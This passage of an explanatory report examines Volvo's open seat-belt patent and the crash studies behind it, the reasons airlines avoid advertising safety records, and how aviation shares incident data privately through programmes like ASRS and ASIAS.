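In a January 2009 press release, Volvo Cars said it had made the patent available to all carmakers "immediately". For the belt's fiftieth anniversary that August, Volvo (2009) called it an "open patent". *Nils Bohlin*, a short biography from the Lemelson-MIT programme for inventors, dates the decision to around 1963, by which time all new Volvos had front seat belts.

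None of these accounts cites a document from the time. A brief search in English and Swedish found no licence, announcement or rival's account from the 1960s, but it did not cover newspaper archives, where one may exist. The American patent names Volvo as the owner and contains no offer of free use. Bohlin reviewed the belt's history at conferences in 1977 and 1981 without mentioning a free patent, although in 1981 he described Volvo's contributions at length. He was speaking to safety specialists and may have thought the licensing irrelevant.

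The different dates may be compatible. Volvo had no American patent to enforce until July 1962, and it did not make the belt standard on cars sold in the United States until 1963, so American carmakers had little reason to ask about it earlier. Alternatively, Volvo may never have made a formal offer and just chosen not to sue. That would have mattered to rivals, because without a written licence to bind it, Volvo could still have decided to enforce the patent later.

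Competitors could have known about the design. In the mid-1960s, Ford and the company that became Klippan, a Swedish belt maker, both obtained American patents for belts that cite Bohlin's. The citations do not show whether either company needed or had Volvo's permission.

The most quoted explanation of Volvo's motive also comes from 2009, when the company was promoting the fiftieth anniversary. In Carsales' *The three-point seatbelt hits major milestone* (2009), the managing director of Volvo's Australian business called the decision "visionary and in line with Volvo's guiding principle of safety". Volvo's own history of the belt suggests a more commercial motive. According to Volvo Cars (2009), Engellau, the company's president, had seen the benefit of giving it a distinct profile, and safety was the obvious choice. He could advance that plan by having every carmaker use a Volvo invention.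 He may also have wanted to save lives, since Volvo says that one of his relatives had died in a crash partly because of the shortcomings of a diagonal belt.

### The study of 28,000 accidents

Volvo also shared evidence about how well the belt worked. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases with Emphasis on Occupant Restraint Value* (Bohlin, 1967) compared belted and unbelted people in the front seats of crashed Volvos, 37,511 people in all, mostly in two models of car. Volvo learned of the crashes when owners brought damaged cars to its dealers for repair under guarantee. A follow-up study, *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973), found crashes the same way, and Volvo employees at the dealers interviewed the owners.

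Almost all the cars had belts, but people used only 26% of them on average. Bohlin found that the belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90%, depending on crash speed and injury type. Unbelted people died in crashes at all speeds, but nobody wearing a belt died below 60 mph. The belt also kept people from being thrown out of the car, and the injuries it caused were slight, mostly bruises and single cracked ribs.

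The finding about 60 mph rests on only 51 deaths, according to *Value of Belts*, a 1968 newspaper report. If belts had made no difference and about a quarter of the people at risk had been wearing them, roughly 13 of the dead would have been belted. Finding none below 60 mph is therefore impressive, but it does not show that belted people always survive below that speed, or how much belts help in faster crashes.

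Bohlin's later studies gave lower figures for injuries overall. He calculated the belt's effectiveness as

effectiveness = 1 − (injury rate with belt / injury rate without belt)

In crashes from 1974 to 1976, about 29% of belted people and 38% of unbelted people were injured, so belted people were about 24% less likely to be injured (1 − 29/38).

| Results published | Crashes | Reduction in injuries |
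|---|---|---|
| 1967 | More than 28,000 | 0 to 90%, depending on speed and type of injury |
| 1973 | About 1,500 | 32% on average |
| 1977 | About 5,000 | 24% for all injuries, 68% for severe and fatal ones |

Bohlin (1977), in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*, explained that the later samples contained more severe crashes and that investigators had begun to count every bruise and scratch. He thought owners interviewed for the 1967 study had often left out these minor injuries.

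A weakness of all these studies is that people chose whether to wear a belt. Older people used belts more often in the 1967 sample, and belt wearers may have driven more carefully. Comparing crashes at similar speeds removes only part of the difference between belt wearers and other people.

The 1967 study also compared Volvo's belt with no belt, so it could not show that the V was better than a competing design. *Value of Belts* mentions a British report that found little significant difference between three-point and diagonal belts. In 1976 a Dutch road-safety institute found little difference between three-point belts and lap belts. Bohlin objected that such comparisons could mix good three-point belts with bad ones. Still, the evidence for wearing a belt was much stronger than the evidence for choosing Volvo's.

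Popular accounts have made the 1967 results simpler and more dramatic. Most of the 37,511 people were not wearing belts, and some of those people died, but SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* says that all of them wore three-point belts and none died. Lemelson-MIT gives a reduction in injury or death of as much as 75%, and Volvo gives a reduction in injuries of 50 to 60%. Ten years later, Bohlin himself summarized the reduction as more than 50% at lower speeds and about 50% at higher ones.

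### Did the free patent spread the belt, or did the law?

Other carmakers were slow to adopt the three-point belt, even in Sweden, although Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* says the open patent led to quick adoption. By 1962, more than 60% of Swedish cars had some kind of belt in the front, and Bohlin believed that Volvo had pushed its competitors along by fitting belts as standard. But most of those belts were diagonal, and until the mid-1960s almost all the three-point belts were in Volvos. If the design was free from 1959, hardly any other carmaker used it for about five years.

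Klippan, which had applied for a patent on a Y-shaped belt in 1957, switched to Volvo's approach in 1964. Saab, Sweden's other carmaker, used Klippan's designs. In July 1966 new Swedish rules barred diagonal belts from seats next to a door and required straps to stay in position under load, which in practice ruled out Y-shaped belts. Bohlin described the rules as largely an adoption of Volvo's thinking from 1959. Swedish law then began to require equipment that Volvo already fitted.

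| Equipment | Standard in Volvos, in at least some markets | Required by Swedish law |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point front belts | 1959 | 1969 models |
| Rear belts | 1967 | 1970 models |
| Self-retracting front belts | 1968 | 1974 models |
| Self-retracting rear belts | 1971 | 1975 models |

*U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt* recounts that the 1966 U.S. safety law led to a requirement for seat belts from the 1968 model year. Bohlin said that, as far as he understood, his 1967 study had played a decisive part in persuading American regulators to keep a rule on shoulder straps, and in Australian decisions to make people wear belts. If he was right, Volvo's published evidence may have done more to spread the belt than its patent policy did. Volvo also had a commercial interest, because a rule requiring shoulder straps would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had not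 yet fitted them.

It also took laws to get more drivers to wear belts. Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and told people to wear them from 1976, but use rose from around 60% to over 90% only after a 40-mark fine took effect on 1 August 1984, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. In Sweden, a 1975 law that made wearing belts compulsory raised use among people in the front seats of recent Volvos from about 70% to 95%.

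The open patent probably removed an obstacle, while regulation was the main reason the belt spread. The two may also have helped each other, since a government might hesitate to require a belt for which one company could charge whatever it liked. That is a guess about how regulators reasoned, because Bohlin's accounts of the rules do not mention patents.

### What Volvo lost and gained

Volvo gave up royalties and the right to keep the design to itself. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so this one would have run until July 1979, more than a decade after belts became mandatory in American cars. But rivals might have avoided paying royalties by meeting the rules with another belt, or by challenging Volvo's patent on the basis of Griswold's.

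Volvo also kept a lead in seat belts without exclusive rights to the design. It had made three-point belts standard ten years before Swedish law required them, and it kept improving the buckle and retractor and added a warning light. In a 1978 survey of 84,000 American motorists, NHTSA found that 44.6% of Volvo drivers were wearing belts, compared with 18.5% of all drivers whose cars had them. Bohlin credited the comfort of Volvo's belts. Cautious people may also have been more likely to buy a Volvo, which would mean the company's safety reputation was attracting customers.

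Volvo still uses the patent in its marketing. Volvo Cars' *Safety is in our DNA* tells customers that sharing it helped save more than a million lives. The figure is Volvo's own estimate, and the company has acknowledged that there are no worldwide statistics to calculate it from. It counts people saved by seat belts, so it cannot show how many would have died if Volvo had charged for the design. The same publicity promotes a new adaptive belt that Volvo engineers invented in 2025, but does not offer to share it.

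Mercedes-Benz has advertised a similar decision about the crumple zone, the part of a car's body that folds in a crash and absorbs energy before it reaches the passengers. The Mercedes engineer Béla Barényi patented the idea in the early 1950s. In an American television commercial decades later, the company said that other carmakers had copied its energy-absorbing body and that it had not enforced its patent. The German patent office counts the crumple zone among the inventions that significantly improved road safety.

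But declining to enforce a patent is a weaker commitment than licensing it, and we cannot tell from the commercial how much Mercedes gave up. Rivals may have found ways to absorb crash energy that the patent did not cover. A crumple zone is also much harder to copy than a belt. Engineers have to design it into the whole front of the car and test how that particular body folds, and they do not get another company's test results with permission to use the principle.

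### What Volvo released in 2019

In March 2019, Volvo Cars launched the E.V.A. (Equal Vehicles for All) Initiative, which it presented as part of a tradition of sharing that began with the seat belt. The company put safety research in a free online library and urged other carmakers to use it. A main point of the initiative was that women run a higher risk of some injuries, including whiplash, partly because of differences in anatomy and neck strength.

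The library holds more than 160 research papers on protecting people in crashes, according to Volvo Cars' *Safety*. They cover injuries from the head to the legs, as well as child safety. Some, such as Bohlin's conference papers from 1977 and 1981, were already public in some form. Volvo Cars' *The E.V.A initiative* calls the collection a "sample" of the company's research and says access to some of it had previously been limited.

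Volvo did not release the database behind the papers, which covers more than 50,000 crashed cars and 80,000 occupants. It says it shares what it learned from the crashes "rather than the database" so that nobody can identify the people involved. Privacy is a good reason to withhold names and medical details, but a weaker one to withhold all of the data, since a company can remove identifying details or publish totals. Without the records, a rival can read Volvo's conclusions about whiplash but cannot check them or look for patterns that Volvo missed. Volvo keeps that ability, as it would with any other trade secret.

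The release was also an advertising campaign. In *The E.V.A. Initiative*, Forsman & Bodenfors, the agency behind it, describes film, print, social media and outdoor advertising around the world. The agency reports more than 25,000 downloads and says that other carmakers embraced the project. Downloads are a poor measure of whether other carmakers changed their cars, and some may have come from students or journalists. Volvo had sold an anti-whiplash seat since 1998, so publicity about women's risk of whiplash also drew attention to a feature of its own cars.

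### Why the belt was easy to share

A seat belt is a separate part that a carmaker could buy from a specialist firm such as Klippan and fit without changing the rest of the car, apart from adding strong mountings. It is mainly a strap, a buckle and some metal fittings, so it is cheap to copy. Anyone could see how it worked by sitting in a Volvo, and the drawings were already public in the patent. Volvo lost possible income by letting others use it, but revealed nothing about its engines or factories. A safety method that is part of how a company trains an AI model may be much harder to separate from the rest of the product.

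Even so, other firms could look at the belt and still miss what mattered most about it. Several manufacturers made three-point belts but left out the low, fixed junction, which kept the lap strap on the pelvis. Bohlin recalled that they chose the Y because it was simpler to install and suited their marketing. Volvo knew from investigating real crashes why the junction mattered, and rivals could learn this only if Volvo published its findings or if they studied enough crashes themselves.

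## Why do airlines not advertise their safety records?

Large airlines hardly ever tell passengers that their safety records beat a rival's, although economic theory suggests that they should want to. Airlines that all offer the same thing have to compete on price, while a safer one could charge more. But crashes are so rare that even a much safer airline would struggle to prove it. A large airline may go ten years without a fatal crash, whereas Volvo studied tens of thousands of car crashes and published what it learned about seat belts. Airlines also fear that any talk of crashes will frighten their own customers.

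### The case for being different

Suppose two airlines fly the same route at similar times and are equally safe. Passengers pick the cheaper one, so each airline undercuts the other until fares only cover costs. Savage shows that both would earn more if one were safer and more expensive. Passengers who care most about safety would pay for the safer airline and the rest would take the cheaper one, so neither airline would gain much by undercutting the other.

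Under the earlier formula, a passenger is indifferent between the two airlines when *θ*, the loss they attach to being in a crash, equals the difference in fares divided by the difference in safety, *S*<sub>H</sub> − *S*<sub>L</sub>.

Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, put the risk of death per flight at about 1 in 2 million for a group that included Brazil, China, Singapore and South Korea, against the 1 in 14 million already mentioned for first-world countries. Treat these as the crash risks of two airlines, and suppose the safer one charges $5 more:

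*θ* = $5 / (1/2,000,000 − 1/14,000,000) ≈ $11.7 million

Only someone who values avoiding death at more than about $11.7 million should pay the extra $5.

Savage also derives the fares that the two airlines would settle on. In a simplified version, being safer costs an airline nothing extra, and passengers' values of *θ* are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. The profit on each ticket is then:

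safer airline: (2*θ*<sub>max</sub> − *θ*<sub>min</sub>)(*S*<sub>H</sub> − *S*<sub>L</sub>) / 3

less safe airline: (*θ*<sub>max</sub> − 2*θ*<sub>min</sub>)(*S*<sub>H</sub> − *S*<sub>L</sub>) / 3

Both profits grow with the difference in safety, so in theory the airlines should make that difference as large as they can, but the amounts are small. If *θ* ranges from $5 million to $20 million, airlines with Barnett's two risks would earn $5.00 and $1.43 a ticket. If the risks were 1 in 14 million and 1 in 7 million, a large gap between two first-world airlines, they would earn 83 cents and 24 cents. Since safety does cost money, the safer airline would earn even less.

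Flying has also become much safer since then. In 2018–2022, the risk of death was about 1 in 80 million per boarding in each of the two safest groups of countries, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. At that risk, a passenger would have to value avoiding death at $400 million for it to make sense to pay $5 more for an airline that never crashed.

Another weakness of the example is that passengers choose between airlines on a particular route. In *World Airline Safety*, Barnett (2015) calculated that on flights between first-world cities and cities elsewhere from 2000 to 2014, the risk was 1 in 2 million with first-world airlines and 1 in 2.5 million with the others. Savage had named these routes as a market where airlines clearly differed in safety, but by Barnett's figures passengers were no safer on the first-world airlines. One explanation is that much of the risk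 comes from the terrain and the airports, which are the same for every airline on the route.

### How much does a clean record prove?

An airline that makes a million flights a year and has a crash rate of 1 in 7 million can expect about 1.43 crashes over ten years, and its chance of having none is *e*<sup>−1.43</sup>, or 24%. An airline of the same size that is twice as safe, at 1 in 14 million, has a 49% chance of a crash-free decade. In 46% of decades, the more dangerous airline would have a record at least as good as the safer one's. An advertisement comparing their records would then be useless or misleading.

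*Airline Safety*, a 1979 study of 58 airlines, found that the fatal accident records of the 18 main American domestic carriers differed by less than would be expected from chance alone. Small airlines are even harder to judge. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reported that World Airways had more than 51 accidents per million departures in 1981–85, four times the rate of the next-worst airline in the sample. That rate came from two accidents, which implies only about 39,000 flights.

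Records can mislead about whole countries too. Malaysian airlines had no passenger deaths from 2000 to 2007, and then Malaysia Airlines lost two full airliners in 2014. Barnett argued that it made no sense to call the country's airlines especially safe in 2008 or especially dangerous after the 2014 losses. Over the whole period, their record did not differ significantly from that of comparable countries. Chance would produce a gap at least that large 22% of the time.

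Crash-test ratings let carmakers avoid this problem, but a crash test can't measure the safety of an airline, which depends on its pilots, mechanics and managers as well as its aircraft.

### Airline safety rankings

Several organisations publish safety rankings anyway. AirlineRatings, an Australian website, monitors more than 300 airlines. According to AFAR's *These Are the World's 25 Safest Airlines*, the site considers accidents over the past five years, serious incidents over the past two, safety audits and fleet age. Its *World's safest airline rankings for 2026* (2026) ranked Etihad first among full-service airlines, followed by Cathay Pacific, Qantas and Qatar Airways.

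Fewer than four points separated first place from fourteenth in AirlineRatings' ranking, and only 1.3 separated first from sixth, according to Aviación al Día's *World's Safest Airlines for 2026* (2026). AirlineRatings' chief executive, Sharon Petersen, said it would be "sensationalist and false" to suggest significant differences among the top 25. The company has considered sorting airlines into tiers, which would fit the evidence better than a numbered list.

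A single event can also move an airline a long way in a safety ranking. Gulf News' *World's safest airlines in 2026 revealed* (2026) reports that AirlineRatings left Singapore Airlines off its 2025 list after a serious turbulence incident, then reinstated it in seventh place after reviewing its safety and training. The airline's underlying risk is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

Euronews' *Which European airlines rank highest in new 10-year safety index?* (2026) describes another ranking, a ten-year index of European airlines published in October 2026, with Aegean, Ryanair and Austrian at the top. It does not contradict AirlineRatings' list, which has no European airline in its first eight. But ten years is too short to compare airlines by fatal crashes, and a ranking that counts lesser incidents depends on how thoroughly airlines record and report them.

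Some of the criteria may still improve safety. For 2026, AirlineRatings gave more weight to preventing turbulence injuries, and airlines could earn credit by joining Turbulence Aware, a scheme for sharing turbulence readings from their aircraft. An airline that wants a higher ranking therefore has a reason to give its rivals useful safety data.

### What else keeps airlines alike

Savage's model also requires passengers to differ in how much they will pay for safety. He expected that they did, since some people cycle without helmets or put off replacing worn tyres, but he knew of no study that had measured this for air travel. Passengers must also act sensibly on what they know. Someone who thinks "it will not happen to me" may ignore a lower risk and notice only the higher fare.

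Airlines can compete on other features that passengers can compare much more easily, such as schedules, legroom and frequent-flyer schemes. Some passengers may take good service as a sign of good safety, but the evidence for that is mixed. One study of nine large American airlines in the 1990s found no link between service complaints and safety problems, while a study of 21 regional airlines found that more complaints were associated with more safety incidents.

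Legal minimum standards remove the least safe airlines from the market, so the remaining ones are more similar in safety. An airline also cannot choose a precise level of safety if it cannot measure its own safety exactly.

Passengers can still avoid an airline they think is dangerous, and they have sometimes had reason to be wary of new ones. After the United States deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, a group of 19 new jet airlines had a passenger death risk of 1 in 870,000 flights, compared with 1 in 11.8 million for established airlines. But avoiding all 19 would have meant avoiding 16 that had no passenger deaths. The other three each had one crash that killed passengers, and most studies that Rose reviewed found that new airlines had no more accidents overall than established ones.

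According to Savage, where small regional jets compete with large ones, many passengers believe that the smaller aircraft are less safe and their pilots less experienced, whether or not this is true. He knew of no study of whether airlines have to charge less for flights on the smaller jets.

### What passengers do after a crash

If passengers left an airline in large numbers after a crash, its rivals would have more reason to advertise their own safety. Researchers have measured how passenger numbers and share prices change after crashes.

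*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compares US airlines' traffic after fatal accidents with the traffic expected had the accidents not happened. Before deregulation, accidents had little or no effect. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airline involved lost traffic equal to about 10 to 15% of one month's volume, mostly in the first two months. Rose points out that this result was at best marginally statistically significant. It may also understate passengers' reaction, since airlines may have cut fares to win them back.

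Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly than American passengers. Savage cites a study by Wong and Yeh of Taiwanese crashes from 1981 to 1999, in which the airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months. The total loss was roughly 55% of one month's traffic, about four times the American figure. Demand for other airlines also fell temporarily, by about 5%. In the American data, the effect on rivals was too small to measure with confidence.

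Passengers can also react to a type of aircraft. Barnett and two colleagues studied bookings on 14 routes after a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989. In the first two weeks, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it. Eight weeks after the crash, DC-10 bookings were within 10% of their earlier level.

The fall in an airline's share price after a crash shows how much profit investors expect it to lose. In Borenstein and Zimmerman's data, the airline's shares fell by about 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal crash of a passenger flight, or $12 million on average in 1990 dollars. Mitchell and Maloney found a fall of about 2.3% over two days when the pilot was at fault, and attributed a third to a half of the loss to higher insurance premiums. These losses are small for a disaster. They also fit poorly with the traffic figures, which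 imply more than $100 million in lost revenue per crash, so at least one of the estimates is probably far off.

Rivals could gain or lose from a crash. Some of the airline's customers may move to them, which is switching, while other people may stop flying altogether, which is spillover. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the two by measuring how far each rival's routes overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed. In simplified form, they estimated:

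rival's abnormal share return = *a* + *b* × overlap

An abnormal return is the part of a share-price change that movements in the wider market do not explain. If the crashed airline's most direct competitors have higher abnormal returns than other airlines, that is evidence of switching. Negative abnormal returns even for airlines that share no routes with it are evidence of spillover. The evidence supported both effects.

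The effect of a crash on rival airlines seems to depend on how many people die. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares fell after crashes with many deaths and rose after those with few. Airlines may therefore benefit from a competitor's small accident, but they have good reason to fear a large one at any airline.

In the days after a crash, airlines typically withdraw their advertisements and cancel promotional events, even if the crash involved another company (Allington, 2015, *When disasters happen, all airlines are affected*). They act as though they expect the crash to hurt them too. A rival that promoted its own safety might gain a few switching customers, but it would also remind everyone of the crash, and it might need its competitors' restraint if it has a crash of its own.

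Safety reputation may matter to airlines even though most crashes provoke only a weak reaction. As Rose argues, passengers who already know that even careful airlines occasionally crash have no reason to think worse of an airline after one accident. They might still leave an airline they thought had become careless, and the fear of losing them could keep airlines careful even if no one ever sees passengers leave for that reason.

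### How safety disappeared from airline advertising

Airlines did advertise safety when flying was new. Crashes killed 61 people in the United States in 1929, equivalent to about 7,000 deaths a year at today's passenger numbers, according to Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn't safe*. Surveys found that fear was the main reason people didn't fly. In 1937 American Airlines ran an advertisement headed "Afraid to Fly?", which told readers they were very unlikely to die in a crash. It brought in more business, according to the company history *American Airlines*. The advertisement defended flying in general, so rivals had little reason to object.

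By the 1960s people were used to flying, and airlines had more to lose by bringing up safety. In April 1967, Pacific Air Lines tried to be frank about the fear of flying in a full-page New York Times advertisement written by the comedian Stan Freberg. Within days, the airline's vice-president of marketing and its director of advertising had lost their jobs over it.

Pan Am still presented itself as the safest and most secure airline in the late 1980s, when terrorists were threatening American flights across the Atlantic. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn believes the bombing persuaded airlines to stop boasting about safety (Linshi, 2015, *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*). The reaction to Pacific's advertisement suggests that airlines had reason to be cautious long before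 then.

The following year, several airlines explained their thinking to the Holmes Report, a public-relations publication. They worried that reassurance would make passengers wonder what was wrong, and that an airline that had boasted about safety would look worse after a crash than one that had not. Delta's public-relations manager said the airline answered questions about safety but never sought coverage. The airlines preferred to let their trade association publicise government safety statistics, because these came from an outside body and favoured no single company.

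Airlines can still hint at their safety. American Airlines promoted the skill and training of its pilots and mechanics, and a competitor told the magazine that American was "riding for a fall". The Israeli airline El Al did not boast about its security, but passengers could see it for themselves because they had to arrive two hours early for thorough checks. El Al was in effect selling a visible feature, as carmakers do with airbags.

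An explicit safety claim is riskier. In the mid-1990s, Kiwi advertised its "perfect safety record" after a ValuJet crash had made passengers nervous about both discount airlines. A few years later, according to Fly the Branded Skies, American regulators shut Kiwi down for safety violations.

### Crandall's offer and Airbus's four engines

In 1991, Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, told a meeting of advertisers that it was time to stop competing on "the thickness of their ham sandwiches" while treating the quality of maintenance as an impolite subject. Advertising Age reported that American had already drawn up storyboards for a commercial, which it would use if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began to publish safety figures for individual airlines. The FAA has not ranked airlines by safety, and American never made the commercial.

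Crandall wanted an outside body to compare airlines' safety, as crash-test ratings had done for carmakers. But crash figures would have been little use for comparing large airlines. The FAA could have used more common events, such as pilots' mistakes or engines that shut down in flight, but airlines would then have had a reason to report fewer of them. Rose mentions that new airlines reported fewer near-collisions than established ones, but they may have had fewer or may simply have reported less. Ranking airlines on such reports would also put at risk the pooling of incident data on which they now rely.

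In 1999, Airbus's four-engined A340 was losing orders to Boeing's twin-engined 777. Airbus then ran an advertisement showing an airliner above a stormy sea, and told readers that over the Pacific "you want to be in the middle of four engines". The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia recounts the episode in Slate's *The Aviation Industry Can't Give In to the Temptation to Compete* (May 2020).

The customers Airbus hoped to win were furious. Gordon Bethune, who ran Continental Airlines, replied that the advertisement made it "more unlikely we would put our confidence in you". Airbus withdrew it. About three years later, Airbus tried a milder slogan, "4 engines 4 long haul", which the industry also condemned.

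This case differs from the others because anyone can count engines, and because airlines know far more about aircraft than passengers do. Airlines already knew how reliable two engines were, but those that flew twin-engined aircraft across oceans had good reason to fear that passengers would believe Airbus's advertisement. An aircraft with four engines is not necessarily safer than one with two, because it also has more engines that can fail.

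Aboulafia says that manufacturers have since gone back to avoiding such comparisons. Even after two fatal crashes led regulators to ground Boeing's 737 Max, he found that neither Airbus nor the airlines that had declined to buy the aircraft used Boeing's troubles as a selling point. He defends the rule against such comparisons, arguing that a company that casts doubt on a rival's safety will damage confidence in flying as a whole. The research on spillover gives his argument some support, but it also suggests that a rival can sometimes gain in the short term.

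### Does silence make flying less safe?

In *Gentlemen's Agreement*, William Voss (2010), then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes aviation safety, wrote that airlines had always agreed not to criticise one another's safety efforts. He thought this agreement had become dangerous. Many leading airlines spent money to do far more than the law required. If passengers could not tell them apart from an airline that did the bare minimum, that airline could undercut them on price and threaten to drive them out of business. Other airlines would then have to cut back on safety, and standards would sink towards the legal minimum.

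Voss did not expect regulators to solve this by raising the minimum. In many countries, a new rule's benefits must outweigh its costs, and crashes had become so rare that a rule was unlikely to prevent one soon. He pointed to American and European plans for stricter limits on pilot fatigue, which were meeting economic resistance even though they had been a public priority since a fatal crash near Buffalo, New York, in early 2009.

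Voss thought some airlines were clearly safer than others, while statisticians have mostly failed to find safety differences among similar airlines. Both could be right, because Voss was talking about effort, such as training and maintenance, which an accident record may not reflect for years.

The evidence on cost pressure is more reassuring than Voss's argument suggests. Deregulation forced American airlines to compete much harder on fares, yet the accident rate of established airlines fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85. The rate of accidents that began with equipment failure, which skimping might have raised, fell by 71%. A separate study found that airlines were waiting longer between jet engine overhauls, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Safety did not decline overall after Voss wrote, either. The worldwide death rate fell from 1 per 7.9 million boardings in 2008–2017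 to 1 per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News.

These figures do not rule out the erosion Voss feared. Better aircraft and collision-warning systems could have hidden a decline in effort, and safety might have improved faster without that decline. Minimum standards also appear to matter a great deal for weaker airlines. In 1978, the FAA tightened its rules on pilots, training and equipment for American commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. Their passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the 1970–78 rate, and Rose considers the new rules a likely cause.

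Voss proposed that airlines publicly set higher standards together and name any airline that refused to meet them. An airline must already pass a safety audit to join the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the main trade body, so the new standards could build on that. An audit like this gives passengers and business customers a simple signal of safety, so they don't have to compare crash records.

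Aboulafia also wants common standards, but thinks an airline that exceeds them should not charge more for it or use it to win customers. This restraint protects public confidence in flying, but it also leaves the more careful airline to bear the extra cost alone, which was Voss's complaint.

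## How do airlines and aircraft makers share safety information?

Airlines share a great deal of safety data privately, though they rarely compare their safety in public. Most of the data passes through organisations that remove the names before other airlines see it. In the United States, this sharing began after a 1974 crash that a warning from another airline might have prevented.

### TWA Flight 514

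On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. It had reached 7,000 feet when the controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles west of Dulles. All 92 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

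A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing warnings to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's account doesn't suggest that United wanted to keep the warning from a competitor.

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, but pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon decided that the reports should go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976.

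### The path of one report

In April 2024, an airline pilot told ASRS about an approach to Reagan National, the airport beside the Potomac River in Washington. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system had warned of a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw the helicopter, and controllers had not mentioned it. The pilot suggested keeping helicopters further from landing aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents, reprinted the full report in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

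Anyone in aviation can file such a report, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it. Other reports stay confidential. A strip on each form identifies the sender, so NASA's analysts can ask for more details. NASA then time-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. The analysts also remove company names and anything in the report that could identify the people involved (NASA, 2021).

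The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, it can still investigate and record the violation. But it will not fine the sender or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
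- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The sender can use the returned strip to prove they reported in time. The pilot in the 2024 case described no violation, so the waiver probably did not matter.

NASA refers urgent hazards to the FAA or another body that can act on them, and puts selected reports in a public database. Nine months after the 2024 report, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near the same airport. NTSB investigators found the report in the database only after the collision.

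By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, about half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. NASA credits the system with contributing to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical times, and to the early development of collision-avoidance systems. But NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. The number of reports is also an unreliable measure of how often something happens, because people choose what to report.

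### From one airline's data to a shared database

Many airlines also run their own version, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Employees report to their company, and a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reviews each report and looks for a remedy. The airline cannot discipline anyone based on a report the committee accepts. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, and another scheme matches their reports with pilots' reports of the same event.

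Airlines also collect data from the recorders on their aircraft, a practice called flight operations quality assurance. Software searches each flight's data for warning signs, such as a collision alert. This catches events that a pilot did not notice or report, but airlines may need the pilot's account to explain them.

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which began in 2007, combines these sources. MITRE, a non-profit research company, removes the identities of the people and companies involved, analyses the data and gives members the totals. An airline can see whether it has a problem more often than other airlines, but not which airline has it least often. ASIAS grew from 42 members in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. It has recorder data from more than 32 million flights. Aircraft makers that contribute data can also use the shared information.

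| Source | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Voluntary reports from anyone in aviation | The public, with names removed |
| ASAP | Voluntary reports from an airline's staff | The airline and its review committee; ASIAS |
| Flight-data monitoring | Readings from aircraft recorders | The airline; ASIAS |
| ASIAS | Combined reports, recorder data and radar data | Members, mostly as totals |

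The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions work through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to decide how to address shared safety problems. They study accidents, look for measures that might have prevented them, and choose the ones that promise the most benefit for the effort. Airlines then adopt these measures voluntarily.

### What the law protects

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules. Under Annex 13 to its founding convention, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries should keep cockpit recordings and witness statements from being used for anything else, unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations. Annex 19 extends similar protection to voluntary reports, with exceptions for conduct such as gross negligence.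 These rules take effect through national law, so the protection varies by country.

American law exempts accepted ASAP reports from public disclosure. According to the FAA's *AC 120 66C Appendix B*, a report can lose this protection if the review committee later finds that it should have been excluded. The committee excludes reports that involve, for example, crime, gross negligence or deliberate falsehood. The FAA also promises not to punish airlines or pilots over flight-monitoring data, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Plaintiffs cannot use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

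Such protection can also keep useful information from people who need it. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific American airline accidents, so its investigators cannot search the database for signs of future accidents. The ASIAS board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the data.

### An audit with no ranking
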